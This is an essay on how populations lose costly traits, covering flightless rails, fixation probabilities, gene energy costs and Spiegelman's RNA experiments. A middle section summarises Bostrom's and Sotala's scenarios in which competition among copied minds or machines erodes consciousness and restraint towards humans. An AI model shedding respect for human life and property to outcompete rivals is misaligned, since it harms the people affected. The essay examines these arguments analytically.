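# Loss of costly traits under selection in biology, and what it suggests about AI

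## Why traits disappear, and why writers on AI care

The Aldabra white-throated rail is a bird that lives only on Aldabra, an atoll in the Seychelles. It cannot fly, although its closest relatives on Madagascar can. In *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* (2019), van de Crommenacker, Bunbury and colleagues used DNA from living birds and museum skins to estimate that the rail lost flight within at most 80,000 to 130,000 years.

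Losses like this one are common. Species in 26 bird families have lost flight, many cave animals have lost their eyes, and many parasites have lost organs that their free-living ancestors needed. Biologists since Darwin have studied what happens to a feature that burdens its bearer without helping it survive or reproduce. Some writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the question because they expect artificial minds to compete and to multiply by copying, and they fear that competition would remove any trait that doesn't help those minds survive or multiply.

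### How a population loses a trait

According to the University of Kent's *New research into flightlessness in the Aldabra rail indicates it could be a distinct species* (2020), a bird on a small island without large predators seldom needs to fly, and flight muscles take a lot of energy to maintain. Even birds that still fly tend to evolve smaller flight muscles and longer legs on small islands, and *Predictable evolution toward flightlessness in volant island birds* (2016) reports larger shifts where there are fewer predator species.

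Rails on Aldabra lost flight twice. Hume and Martill's *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails* describes wing bones of a flightless rail that lived there before the sea last covered the whole atoll and killed its land animals. It also describes a leg bone from after the atoll re-emerged, already shaped like that of a bird losing flight. New rails had flown in, most likely from Madagascar, and their descendants were losing flight too. The flood dates to roughly 136,000 to 118,000 years ago and the leg bone to about 100,000, so the second loss was well under way within a few tens of thousands of years.

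The rails lost flight over generations, not within any one bird's lifetime. A *mutation* is a change in one individual's DNA, which its offspring may inherit. Suppose a mutation slightly weakens a rail's flight muscles. Where rails have to escape predators, carriers of the mutation will probably leave fewer young than their neighbours. On Aldabra they may leave more, because the energy the muscles would have burned can go into eggs. *Fitness* is the expected number of descendants or copies that a variant leaves, relative to its competitors, and *natural selection* is the process by which fitter variants become more common. Geneticists express a difference in fitness as a *selection coefficient*, s. If s is 0.01, carriers leave on average 1% more descendants per generation than non-carriers. If s is negative, they leave fewer, and if s is zero, the mutation is neutral.

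A variant's fitness depends on its surroundings, so it does not predict how the variant will do when those surroundings change. After cats reached Aldabra, the flightless rails disappeared from two of its islands.

Chance also affects which variants spread. A storm may kill the only carrier of a helpful mutation before it breeds. *Genetic drift* is random change in how common a variant is. It is stronger in small populations, for the same reason that ten coin tosses are more likely than ten thousand to stray far from half heads. Real populations usually drift more than idealised populations of the same size, partly because some members leave many young and others none. Geneticists therefore use the *effective population size*, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. A variant reaches *fixation* when every member of a population carries it.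 A population loses a trait, in the evolutionary sense, when variants that disable it reach fixation.

How likely is that? Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, restate a formula from the geneticists Malécot and Kimura that the field has used for decades. Take a population of N individuals, each with one copy of every gene (animals mostly carry two, which changes the formula slightly). A mutation that has just appeared in one of them reaches fixation with probability

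φ ≈ (1 − e^(−2·Ne·s/N)) / (1 − e^(−2·Ne·s))

With Ne equal to N, the formula gives these values:

| Effect of the mutation | Population of 10 | Population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% benefit (s = 0.01) | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| No effect (s = 0) | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% harm (s = −0.01) | 9.1% | about 4 in 100 billion |

In the population of ten, drift almost entirely determines the outcome. In the population of a thousand, the helpful mutation is twenty times as likely to take over as the neutral one, and the harmful one has practically no chance. Yet even the helpful mutation fails to take over 98 times out of 100. The risk of loss is highest at the start, while only a few copies exist. In a population of constant size, a mildly beneficial mutation has about a 37% chance of vanishing in its first generation. Joshi and colleagues add that these odds can shift a great deal if the mutation also changes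 how many individuals the environment can support.

The boundary between the two regimes is roughly where s equals 1/Ne. The review *Molecular Population Genetics* points out that the same mutation can therefore behave as neutral in a species with a small effective population and come under selection in a species with a large one.

The tiny figure in the last row of the table explains why working traits last. Mutations that damage eyes or wings keep arising, but selection keeps removing them as long as the organism needs its eyes or wings. Biologists call this *purifying selection*. *Relaxed selection* is the weakening or removal of a source of selection that used to maintain a trait. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews its consequences. One of the paper's main cautions is that several sources of selection usually act on a trait, so removing one leaves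 the others. Flightless steamer-ducks, for example, still need wings to row across the water, though wings of a somewhat different kind.

One gene often influences several traits, which is called *pleiotropy*. A useless trait may persist because the mutations that would remove it also damage something the animal needs. Lahti and colleagues call this "buttressing pleiotropy", but acknowledge that nobody had yet demonstrated it directly in a natural population. Pleiotropy can also speed up a loss. When fruit flies evolve to lay more eggs early in life, they become worse at surviving starvation and drought. In a laboratory, where food and water never run out, selection for early egg-laying therefore reduces their hardiness.

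### Costly, nearly free, and merely valued

Three situations are easy to run together under the word "useless".

Some useless traits are also costly, such as the flight muscles of the Aldabra rail. A mutation that shrinks these muscles has a positive *s*, so selection speeds their loss. Lahti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cost. A *constitutive cost*, such as the energy needed to build the trait, arises in every environment, but the trait's benefit used to outweigh it. A *contingent cost* arises only in some environments. Legs, for example, probably became a hindrance once the ancestors of snakes began to burrow.

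Some traits take a lot of energy. In *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026) calculated that the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* uses about a tenth of its energy budget to make and revive a spore, a dormant cell that can survive heat, radiation and starvation. Many bacterial lineages have lost the ability to form spores, and Karakoç and colleagues conclude that this energy use can favour mutations that disable it.

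A trait may also be useless but barely reduce fitness. Then a mutation that disables it has an s close to zero, so selection has little effect, and the trait decays only as such mutations arise and drift to fixation. For spore formation, Karakoç and colleagues cite models in which decay by this route alone takes around 100 million generations. The review *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* reports that in insects and other arthropods that have switched to reproducing without sex, the females' sexual traits seem to shrink more than the males'. An unused sexual trait is likely to reduce a female's fitness, whereas males in these species are so rare that their traits make almost no difference.

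Whether a trait is "nearly free" depends on population size. A fitness cost of one part in 100,000 is too small for selection to act on effectively when the effective population size (Ne) is a thousand, but not when it is ten million. Where costs are substantial, they seem to be the main influence on how quickly a trait disappears. "The biggest reason why a trait goes away quickly is because it's costly," Lahti says in *Study examines the evolutionary fate of 'useless' traits*, a summary from NESCent, the American research centre that supported the review.

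Finally, a trait may be useful to its bearer, or valued by us, without increasing its bearer's fitness. Good health at eighty is useful, but selection on it is weak because people that age have few or no children still to come. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) notes that couples in developed countries often choose to have far fewer children than they could support. This may make their lives better, but it lowers their fitness.

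Selection acts on a trait we value as it does on any other, though someone would mind losing it. If the trait reduces the number of descendants, selection acts against it, as it did against the rail's flight muscles. If it has almost no effect on that number, it may persist. In the biological literature, "useless" means only that a trait doesn't help an organism leave descendants.

### The claim about artificial minds

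Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing good outcomes because it has produced ever more complex, knowing and conscious creatures. He describes two scenarios in which it does not. Both rely on "uploading", a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain in detail and run it as software.

In Bostrom's first scenario, which he calls the mindless outsourcers, uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as those that handle arithmetic or language, and to connect parts taken from different minds. Parts built to a common standard work together more easily and earn more. Hiring a specialist module then becomes cheaper than keeping one's own ability, first for accounts, then for conversation, and eventually for decisions about one's own life. Uploads who insist on doing things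 themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, enjoy it but are less efficient, and over time they lose out. The result may be a rich and technologically brilliant society with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom grants that the most efficient bundle of modules might be roughly the size of a human mind, because the parts may need tailoring to one another, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that.

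In the second scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", consciousness survives, but humour, love, games, art and friendship become rare or disappear. Our taste for these things was adaptive in our evolutionary past, but in future the adaptive behaviour might be endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom calls the minds that keep consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic agents". If rivals outcompeted them, they might run out of resources and die, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. He counts the milder outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. It could also happen quickly, because a copied mind needs no childhood and a population of uploads might double in days or less.

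He expressly sets aside cases in which evolution erodes complexity. The outsourcers' world becomes more complex as the minds in it disappear, so his scenario differs from the shrinking of a genome or the loss of an organ.

Bostrom also considers how play and display might survive. Many animals and people devote a lot of energy and resources to things with no direct use, and one explanation is *costly signalling*. Only a fit peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of fitness. If jokes and poetry work like that, they raise fitness, and competition might preserve them. Bostrom has three doubts about this. Much natural display serves to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. Advanced minds might prove their qualities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders today check bank statements rather than wristwatches. And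 the signals that survived might have no value in themselves. He gives the example of the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of north-western America, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

Bostrom argues that if competition favours mindless or joyless beings, only a "singleton" could prevent that outcome. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could change which traits succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing. Any smaller power that tried this would fall behind its rivals. Bostrom does not claim that either scenario will happen, and he says we have no strong reason to think that evolution does or does not tend that way by default.

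Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) borrows both scenarios and adds the biological comparison that Bostrom leaves out. It opens with Sol Spiegelman's viral RNA, which shrank from 4,500 units to 220 over 74 rounds of copying in the laboratory, and then turns to fish that lose their sight in dark caves. Sotala explains both by the limits an environment places on which organisms can live in it. When a limit disappears, whatever an organism kept because of it becomes a burden. Sotala argues that human nature covers only a small part of the range of possible minds, and that we stay within it because we cannot merge our minds, rewrite our desires or copy the best workers at will. The essay predicts that technology will loosen these limits one after another, and that some people will then shed what they no longer need, forcing the rest to do the same or lose to them.

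One of the limits Sotala lists is our inability to build superintelligent machines. Once we can build them, machines that don't respect human life and property may outcompete those that do. This loss differs from the ones Bostrom describes because competition would remove restraint towards people, which matters to us whether or not the machines are conscious. Sotala is also much gloomier than Bostrom. He doubts that a singleton would work and expects humanity to vanish eventually, though one reader commented on the essay that human development had so far gone in the opposite direction.

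### Which parts of the claim biology can inform

Evidence from living things bears on some of this. Biologists can study how fast costly traits disappear, whether they disappear entirely or leave a remnant, and what slows the loss, such as a second use for the trait, a small population or a gene with two functions. The evidence is uneven even on these points. In 2009, Lahti and colleagues thought their predictions about speed could not be properly tested in natural populations, because researchers had measured too few of the costs and often did not know how long selection had been relaxed.

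Whether a lost trait was worth having is a separate question from why it disappeared. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good. Nor is losing a trait always bad, and few people would regret a rail's loss of its flight muscles. The claim that a mind without play or consciousness would be worse than ours depends on a judgement about what is valuable. Bostrom and Sotala both make that judgement, and they do not derive it from the biology.

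## What theory predicts about the speed of loss

We can use the fixation probabilities of Malécot and Kimura to calculate how fast a useless gene disappears, either through drift alone or when selection also acts against it because it lowers fitness. For plausible numbers, selection makes the loss more than two hundred times faster.

### Loss by drift and loss by selection

Imagine a population of N individuals, each with one copy of a gene that has become useless but costs nothing. Let u be the chance per generation that a mutation disables a working copy. About N × u newly broken copies appear each generation, and each has a 1/N chance of reaching fixation, like any other neutral variant. The N cancels out, so disabling mutations reach fixation at the rate u in small and large populations alike. After t generations the gene still works with probability e^(−ut), which falls to one half when

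t = ln 2 / u ≈ 0.69 / u

If u is one in a million, the half-life is about 690,000 generations. If u is one in 100 million, it is 69 million generations, close to the roughly 100 million that Karakoç and colleagues cite for the decay of spore formation by drift alone. These are averages. Complete loss in any one large population takes longer, because a neutral mutation that reaches fixation by drift takes about 2N generations to do so.

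Now suppose that the gene costs its bearer 1% of its fitness, so that a broken copy has an s of 0.01. Broken copies arise as often as before, but each now has a probability of about 2s of escaping chance extinction while it is rare. With N at one million and u at one in a million, the average wait for a broken copy that will succeed is

1 / (N × u × 2s) = 1 / (1 × 0.02) = 50 generations

That copy still has to spread. Each generation multiplies the ratio of broken to working copies by about 1 + s. The ratio starts near 1/N and has to reach about N, which is an increase by a factor of N², and that takes

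ln(N²) / s = (2/s) × ln N ≈ 200 × 13.8 ≈ 2,800 generations

While the first successful mutation spreads, another arises about every 50 generations, so the population will probably end up with several different breaks in the same gene.

The same population gives these approximate times for other costs:

| Cost of keeping the gene | Wait (generations) | Spread (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 280 |
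| 1% | 50 | 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 28,000 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 280,000 |
| None | half-life of 690,000 in all | |

In a large population, most of the time is taken up by the spread of the mutation that removes the trait. In a smaller population of 10,000, if the trait lowers fitness by 1%, the wait for a mutation that goes on to spread rises to 5,000 generations, and the spread falls to about 1,800. Variants already present before the environment changed, known as standing genetic variation, can remove the wait altogether.

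Most traits depend on many genes, and the chances of breaking them add up. If a break in any one of a hundred genes ruins the trait, the neutral half-life falls from 690,000 generations to 6,900. Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein (2012) also point out in *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress* that a random mutation is more likely to impair a trait's function than to maintain or improve it. Lahti and colleagues describe one field measurement of this decay in trembling aspen, a tree that often reproduces by cloning itself. Pollen counts from clones of different ages implied that sexual fitness was declining by 0.01% to 0.1% a year, which would halve it in roughly 700 to 7,000 years.

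### When a cost is too small to matter

A cost speeds up loss only if the population is large enough. Compared with a neutral mutation, one that saves its carrier a cost of s is more likely to reach fixation by the factor

2·Ne·s / (1 − e^(−2·Ne·s))

When Ne × s is 0.01, the factor is 1.01, meaning that successful mutations occur only 1% more often than under drift alone. The factor rises to 1.1 when Ne × s is 0.1, 2.3 when it is 1, and 200 when it is 100. Biologists call a cost "invisible to selection" when Ne × s is well below 1, though the gene still decays at the neutral pace. Slightly harmful mutations can also spread by drift below this threshold. In small asexual populations, their build-up, which geneticists call Muller's ratchet, can damage useful genes as well.

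Applying the threshold requires a value for s. Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, estimated it from how much ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, a cell needs to copy a gene's DNA, transcribe it into RNA and make the protein. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a book chapter that draws on their work, converts this total into a selection coefficient. A gene that takes up a fraction c of the energy a cell uses in its lifetime delays cell division by about that fraction, so s is about 0.69 × c. *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation* (2018) offers theoretical support for the conversion.

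For an average gene in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the DNA requires about 100,000 ATP per cell division, the RNA a few times as much, and the protein about 30 million. A mutation that silences an unneeded gene without deleting it therefore saves nearly all of this energy. The disabled gene, called a *pseudogene*, uses far less energy than the working gene did, so selection to delete it is much weaker than selection to silence it was.

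By this accounting, s lies between one in a million and one in a thousand for almost all *E. coli* genes. Free-living bacteria typically have an Ne of around 100 million, which is large enough for selection to act on even the smallest of these values. Loss would still spread slowly. With N at 100 million, the spread formula gives about 37,000 generations for genes at the top of that range and 37 million for those at the bottom.

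In larger organisms, both Ne and s are smaller. Bigger cells have bigger energy budgets, so a gene's share can fall to one part in a billion, and Ne falls to about a million in invertebrates and as low as 10,000 in some vertebrates. A useless stretch of 100,000 DNA letters takes about a millionth of a typical animal cell's energy budget. At an Ne of 10,000, that gives an Ne × s below 0.01, which is too low for selection to remove the stretch because of the energy it uses. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* (Schavemaker and Lynch, 2025) reports that selection can act on the duplication of any gene in yeast, but not of many genes in a nematode worm or in thale cress, a small flowering plant. Losing an eye or a flight muscle saves much more energy than losing its genes alone, because building and running the organ takes far more energy than carrying the genes.

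Estimates based on energy use may understate the full burden on the cell. In one experiment that Schavemaker and Lynch discuss, researchers made *E. coli* produce the proteins for digesting lactose when there was no lactose. Growth slowed by more than a simple proportional relationship would predict, perhaps because the surplus proteins interfered with other parts of the cell. But cells also tolerate a lot of apparent waste. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* found that genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31% of protein production in *E. coli*, or about 22% after a correction for genes that back each other up. However, the bacteria were growing on a simple glucose medium, and some of those proteins may well be useful in other conditions.

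The energy figures are in dispute. Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, argues that Lynch and Marinov overstated the energy *E. coli* needs to make an amino acid, the building block of proteins, about 84-fold. Most of their 23.5 ATP is energy the cell could have gained by burning the raw materials instead. Martin counts only the net ATP spent, which averages 0.28. *The Costs of Cellular Features* defends including the forgone energy because a cell has to replace the diverted materials, which delays its division. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, replies that this method implies a need for 44 billion ATP per division, about four times what growing *E. coli* cells produce.

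Martin and Lynch are arguing mainly about how complex cells originated, and much of their disagreement cancels out for the loss of a single gene, because what matters there is the gene's share of the cell's energy budget. Martin's correction lowers the estimate for each amino acid from 27.5 to about 4.3 ATP, and both figures include 4 ATP for linking it into a protein. The correction also lowers the whole cell's budget about fourfold, so the gene's share falls by only about a third. An error of that size matters little when costs and population sizes each vary over several orders of magnitude. Martin also accepts that the disputed method can approximate a small added burden such as a plasmid, a loop of extra DNA that some bacteria carry.

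### Costs that change, and traits that come in bundles

The formulas assume a fixed cost and a gene that does only one thing. Lahti and colleagues' framework covers cases where these assumptions don't hold. Constitutive costs, which a trait imposes everywhere, can shrink with time. Insecticide resistance in *Culex* mosquitoes depends partly on an altered enzyme that also works less well in the nervous system, and resistant mosquitoes are often worse off where nobody sprays. But further mutations can compensate for such side effects, so an older trait may have a lower cost. In one population of potato beetles, a cost of resistance declined between 1999 and 2005.

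Contingent costs, which depend on the environment, can be very large. On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, a parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song. According to Johnson and colleagues, a mutation that silences the males' wings spread from near zero to 91% of males within 16 to 20 generations. If it started at 1%, that spread requires a selection coefficient (s) of 0.4 to 0.5, far higher than energy savings could plausibly produce.

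Pleiotropy can help preserve a useless trait or speed its loss. It can also link two useless traits, so that each adds to the selection against the other.

Lahti and colleagues picture all this as a curve of fitness against the size or intensity of a trait. Before the change, the curve has a peak at the trait's current value. Afterwards it can take five shapes:

| New shape of the curve | Example | Predicted decay |
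|---|---|---|
| Flat | All selection on the trait has gone | Slow, by drift |
| Flat towards less of the trait, still falling towards more | Escape behaviour that no predator triggers | Slow, by drift |
| Same peak, gentler slopes | Male fish displays in murky water | Slowest, or none |
| Peak at a lower value | Pollen in plants that reproduce without sex but need some pollen to form seeds | Fast |
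| A mixture of these | Cavefish eyes | Fast, while reduction still pays |

The flat curves correspond to the neutral formula, and the lowered peak corresponds to the selected formula. A lowered peak also explains why decay may stop partway. Once a trait has shrunk to its new best size, or to a size at which its cost is negligible, selection no longer favors a smaller one, and the species keeps a *vestige*, a remnant that has lost its main function.

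The framework has eight possible outcomes, with no sharp boundaries between them. A trait may persist because it still has a use. Some bushcrickets, for example, no longer need hearing to find mates but may still use it to detect bats. A trait may also persist in a modified form for a new use, or with no use at all. Lahti and colleagues are cautious about concluding that a trait has no use, because hidden uses are hard to rule out. Their candidate is the food-gathering apparatus of certain worm larvae that no longer feed.

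Traits can also weaken or disappear without genetic change, either reversibly or permanently. Moose that grow up without predators are less vigilant, but mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become watchful again. In some ant castes, development permanently stops wing growth. Traits that an animal does not express largely escape selection, so the genes behind them can last longer. This may be one reason behaviour often outlasts anatomy, as in Californian ground squirrels that still recognise rattlesnakes but have lost nearly all their resistance to the venom.

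Two outcomes leave a vestige, sometimes through both genetic decay and lack of use. A cave-dwelling molly, for instance, has reduced eyes but can still choose mates by sight in a lit laboratory. The eighth outcome is complete loss of the trait, although part of its development usually remains. Dolphin embryos, for example, still begin to grow hind limbs.

Lahti and colleagues concluded that selection had contributed to trait loss in most of the studies that specifically tested for it, whereas a decade earlier biologists had generally assumed slow, neutral decay. Researchers may tend to look where a cost is already obvious, so we can't infer from this how often costs drive the loss of useless traits in general. Biologists also could not yet check the predicted speeds, because they lacked both measured costs and dates for when selection relaxed.

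### Attempts to measure the speed

Geffroy, Sadoul and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene*, had better data on timing. They pooled studies of defences against predators in animals from mammals to molluscs, and counted the generations each population had spent in contact with people. The defences reached their lowest level after about 30 generations of domestication and about 90 of urban life. Captive animals that were not deliberately bred showed a similar decline, but it was not statistically significant.

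New mutations could hardly spread so fast. For one to spread through even a thousand animals in 30 generations, s would have to be nearly 0.5 under the formula. Much of the change must have come from genetic variation already present, from breeders choosing tame animals and, in towns, from bolder individuals moving in. Geffroy and colleagues also think that learning and development explain at least part of the urban decline. The figures of 30 and 90 generations therefore measure the speed of behavioural change, which is only partly genetic.

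Controlled breeding avoids some of these problems. In *What are the costs of learning?*, researchers bred parasitic wasps for fast learning for ten generations, then stopped or weakened the selection. The wasps still differed from unselected ones at generation 36, which fits the study's finding that constitutive costs were modest. This doesn't show that the costs were negligible, because a 1% reduction in fitness would shift the ratio of fast-learning to ordinary variants by only about a quarter over 26 generations, which would be hard to detect.

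### Signs of relaxed selection in genomes

When nobody observed a loss, biologists compare genes between species. Some changes in a gene's DNA alter the protein, and others are silent. dN/dS is the rate of protein-altering changes divided by the rate of silent ones, with each rate adjusted for the number of sites where such a change could occur. Purifying selection removes most protein-altering changes, which keeps the ratio well below 1. In a gene with no function, the ratio drifts towards 1. A ratio above 1 suggests that selection favoured new versions of the protein.

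*Molecular evolution of anthocyanin pigmentation genes following losses of flower color* applied this to plants whose flowers had lost their pigment. In two pigment genes, the ratio was about twice as high in the unpigmented lineages. It stayed below 1, so selection still preserved the genes to some extent. Further tests found no sign that selection had favoured new versions of them. The ratio also rose in a third gene, but too little to be statistically convincing.

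A raised ratio is ambiguous because it can result from relaxed selection on a whole gene or from strong selection for change in a small part of it. *Convergent Evolution Associated with the Loss of Developmental Diapause* compared bees that had lost a dormant stage with bees that had kept it, and found that 336 groups of genes had evolved faster in the bees that had lost it, through either weaker constraint or adaptation. A widely used program called RELAX tries to separate relaxed selection from selection for change by testing whether both the slowest and the fastest-changing parts of a gene have moved towards a ratio of 1, but the separation is imperfect. In *A histone demethylase links the loss of plasticity to nongenetic inheritance*, five of the 18 genes with signs of relaxed selection also showed signs of selection for change. *Plastome evolution in Santalales involves relaxed selection*,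 which covers mistletoes and their relatives, found that repeated runs of RELAX on the same data sometimes gave significantly different answers, yet most studies report a single run.

Even with a clear dN/dS result, we can't tell whether selection or drift disabled a gene. Selection against a costly trait may fix one disabling mutation within a few thousand generations, but the broken gene then accumulates neutral changes for as long as it survives. Millions of years later, its dN/dS may look the same as that of a gene that drift disabled.

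## Laboratory experiments on RNA and self-copying programs

In test-tube experiments, researchers can control when a sequence becomes useless and how much of a disadvantage it is to keep. They can also freeze samples along the way to see what disappeared and when.

### Spiegelman's experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind used Qβ (Q-beta), a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Its genes are made of RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit called bases. In nature, this RNA has to enter a cell, direct the cell to make the virus's coat and part of a copying enzyme called a *replicase*, and then serve as the template from which the replicase makes more RNA. Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois had learned to purify the replicase, which can copy viral RNA in a tube without a cell. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*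 (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman asked what would happen to the RNA if all it had to do was multiply as fast as possible.

The experimenters put 0.2 micrograms of viral RNA into a quarter of a millilitre of liquid with replicase and the building blocks of RNA, and incubated it for 20 minutes at 35°C. Then they moved 0.02 ml into a fresh tube that contained replicase and building blocks but no RNA, and repeated this for 74 transfers. This method is called *serial transfer*. After the first 13 reactions they cut the incubation to 15 minutes, and later to 10, 7 and finally 5, so that the molecules that finished copying first made up more of each transferred sample.

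RNA that could infect bacteria stopped appearing after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, the researchers could detect no newly made RNA of the original size. The molecules kept shrinking in steps and ended up 83% shorter. The final variant built up RNA 2.6 times as fast as the viral RNA did. Since each molecule was 17% as long, new molecules formed 2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15 times as fast. Shortening alone would explain roughly a sixfold gain, so Mills and colleagues inferred that the variant also worked better with the enzyme than the viral RNA had.

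Each transfer spans more than one generation, because moving 0.02 ml into 0.25 ml dilutes the RNA 12.5-fold, and the RNA must then double log₂(12.5) ≈ 3.6 times to regain its former concentration. The 74 transfers therefore amount to about 270 doublings. By the same calculation, infectious RNA disappeared after about 15 doublings and full-length RNA after about 33. These figures are rough because the yield varied from tube to tube.

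This is far faster than the losses calculated in the previous section, where a gene that lowered fitness by 1% took about 2,800 generations to disappear from a population of a million. The first tube held about 100 billion RNA molecules, so drift hardly mattered. For a single shortened copy to overtake that many within 33 doublings, its ratio to the full-length RNA had to slightly more than double each time, which means a selection coefficient (s) of about 1. A smaller advantage would have been enough if many shortened copies were present early on. *Mutation, Competition and Selection as Measured with Small RNA Molecules* (Biebricher, 2007), by a chemist who worked with the same enzyme for decades, illustrates how strong such selection can be with an RNA that copies at a tenth of its rival's speed. The faster RNA multiplies ten-billion-fold in the time the slower one takes to multiply tenfold.

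Popular accounts often get the size of the 1967 product wrong. NCCR RNA & Disease's *Spiegelman's Monster* describes a strand of 4,500 bases that shrank to 220 in 74 generations, and Sotala's essay on human nature uses the same lengths. The real product was more than twice as long. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put it at 550 bases out of 3,600, and the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* puts it at 470 out of 3,300. Both full lengths are estimates, because nobody had yet sequenced the viral RNA. The figure of 220 seems to come from another molecule, 218 bases long, which Daniel Kacian, Spiegelman and colleagues reported in 1972. That molecule appeared in reactions to which nobody had added viral RNA, so it was not what remained of the virus after 74 transfers.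 The nickname has also changed meaning. According to the National Library of Medicine, Spiegelman's "little monster" was the synthetic viral RNA that his laboratory had made earlier, which could still infect bacteria.

### What the RNA could not lose

The surviving 17% of the viral RNA kept the features that the replicase, the enzyme that copies it, recognises. Mills and colleagues noted that random fragments of the RNA cannot complete a round of copying. The replicase accepts very few templates because the cell's own RNA vastly outnumbers the virus's inside a bacterium, and an enzyme that copied everything it met would be of little use to the virus. Any mutant that lost the recognised features therefore left no copies, however short it was. The review *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* adds that, strictly speaking, the RNA never copied itself, since the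 enzyme did the copying.

Those features lie mainly in how the RNA folds. *Nucleotide sequence of microvariant RNA* (Mills, Kramer and colleagues, 1975) compared the molecule from 1972 with another only 114 bases long. The replicase copied both, yet their sequences had no significant similarity. Biebricher reports that the many short RNAs the enzyme copies share a few bases at each end, a folded stem at the front and a loose tail at the back. These features are necessary but not enough. When Biebricher's group designed RNAs with them, the replicase barely copied the molecules until mutations improved them.

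Selection for speed does not always favor shorter RNAs. Some of the RNAs that Biebricher describes began at 25 to 40 bases, copied slowly, and grew longer over later transfers, mostly by duplicating or inserting pieces of sequence. In very salty solutions, a 135-base RNA repeatedly replaced an 86-base one. In terms of Lahti and colleagues' fitness curves, Spiegelman's conditions moved the peak to a much shorter length, but not to the shortest possible one.

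The enzyme sets that length, but rapid shortening is not unique to Qβ. Thirty years after the original experiment, the chemist Manfred Eigen's group used a different copying system, built from an HIV enzyme and one from another virus, and started it with a 220-base piece of HIV's RNA. Two much shorter molecules, 48 and 54 bases long, appeared within two transfers and displaced the original over the next thirty.

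### Selection for something other than speed

Biebricher recalls that some scientists scoffed at the 1967 experiment as "a search for the best carcass". By the end of it, the RNA had lost its ability to infect a cell and could only serve as a template. But the same method can produce new abilities when conditions favor them.

Levisohn and Spiegelman cut the supply of one of RNA's four building blocks to 2% of the usual amount for ten transfers, and then to 1% for forty more. At the 1% level, the resulting RNA doubled every 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 minutes for a variant that had evolved with plentiful supplies. The two variants hardly differed in length or composition, so the faster copying probably did not come from shrinking or from using less of the scarce building block. The new RNA also did better when any of the other three building blocks was scarce. Levisohn and Spiegelman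 suspected that it folded differently and so changed how the enzyme worked.

They then added tubercidin triphosphate, which slows copying because it is a faulty imitation of one of RNA's building blocks. Further selection in its presence cut the doubling time from 4.1 minutes to 2.0. Without it, the resistant RNA and its parent both doubled in 1.0 minute, so resistance was no detectable disadvantage under ordinary conditions, unlike much of the insecticide resistance in *Culex* mosquitoes.

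Sumper and Luce, at Eigen's institute in Göttingen, left out the template. In *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures* (1975), they found that highly purified replicase still produced RNA after a delay, and that this RNA could then multiply. To test whether the source was contamination with stray RNA, they lowered the concentration of building blocks until the enzyme produced nothing by itself. About five added strands were still enough to start copying, whereas for contamination to explain the earlier result, their usual mixture would have had to contain at least 10,000 strands. They concluded that the enzyme had assembled the first templates itself.

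RNA-copying reactions run with ethidium bromide or acridine orange, two dyes that block the copying of ordinary RNA, produced resistant molecules of only 90 to 100 bases. Some of those from the acridine orange reactions could multiply only when the dye was present, which shows that even a very short RNA can be highly specialised.

### RNA that has to encode its own enzyme

Spiegelman supplied the replicase in his tubes. Norikazu Ichihashi, Ryo Mizuuchi and colleagues in Japan built a system in which the RNA has to carry the gene for the key part of the Qβ replicase. This "host" RNA is about 2,040 bases long, and the researchers add the machinery that *E. coli* uses to turn genes into proteins.

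In an open tube, the replicase in such a system copies any suitable RNA it meets, including mutants that have lost the replicase gene. These mutants are parasites, since they depend on an enzyme that other molecules encode. They can keep shrinking because nothing preserves the gene and the replicase copies shorter molecules faster. The review *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* calls this "survival of the shortest". According to *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles*, the parasites often crowd out the hosts until all copying stops, including their own.

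Compartments change the outcome because they keep an enzyme close to the RNA that encoded it. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020) enclosed the system in water droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in oil. A droplet with only parasites produces nothing, while one with only hosts can produce many more hosts. Every five hours, for 120 rounds, the researchers replaced 80% of the droplets with fresh ones and stirred the mixture hard so that droplets fused and split.

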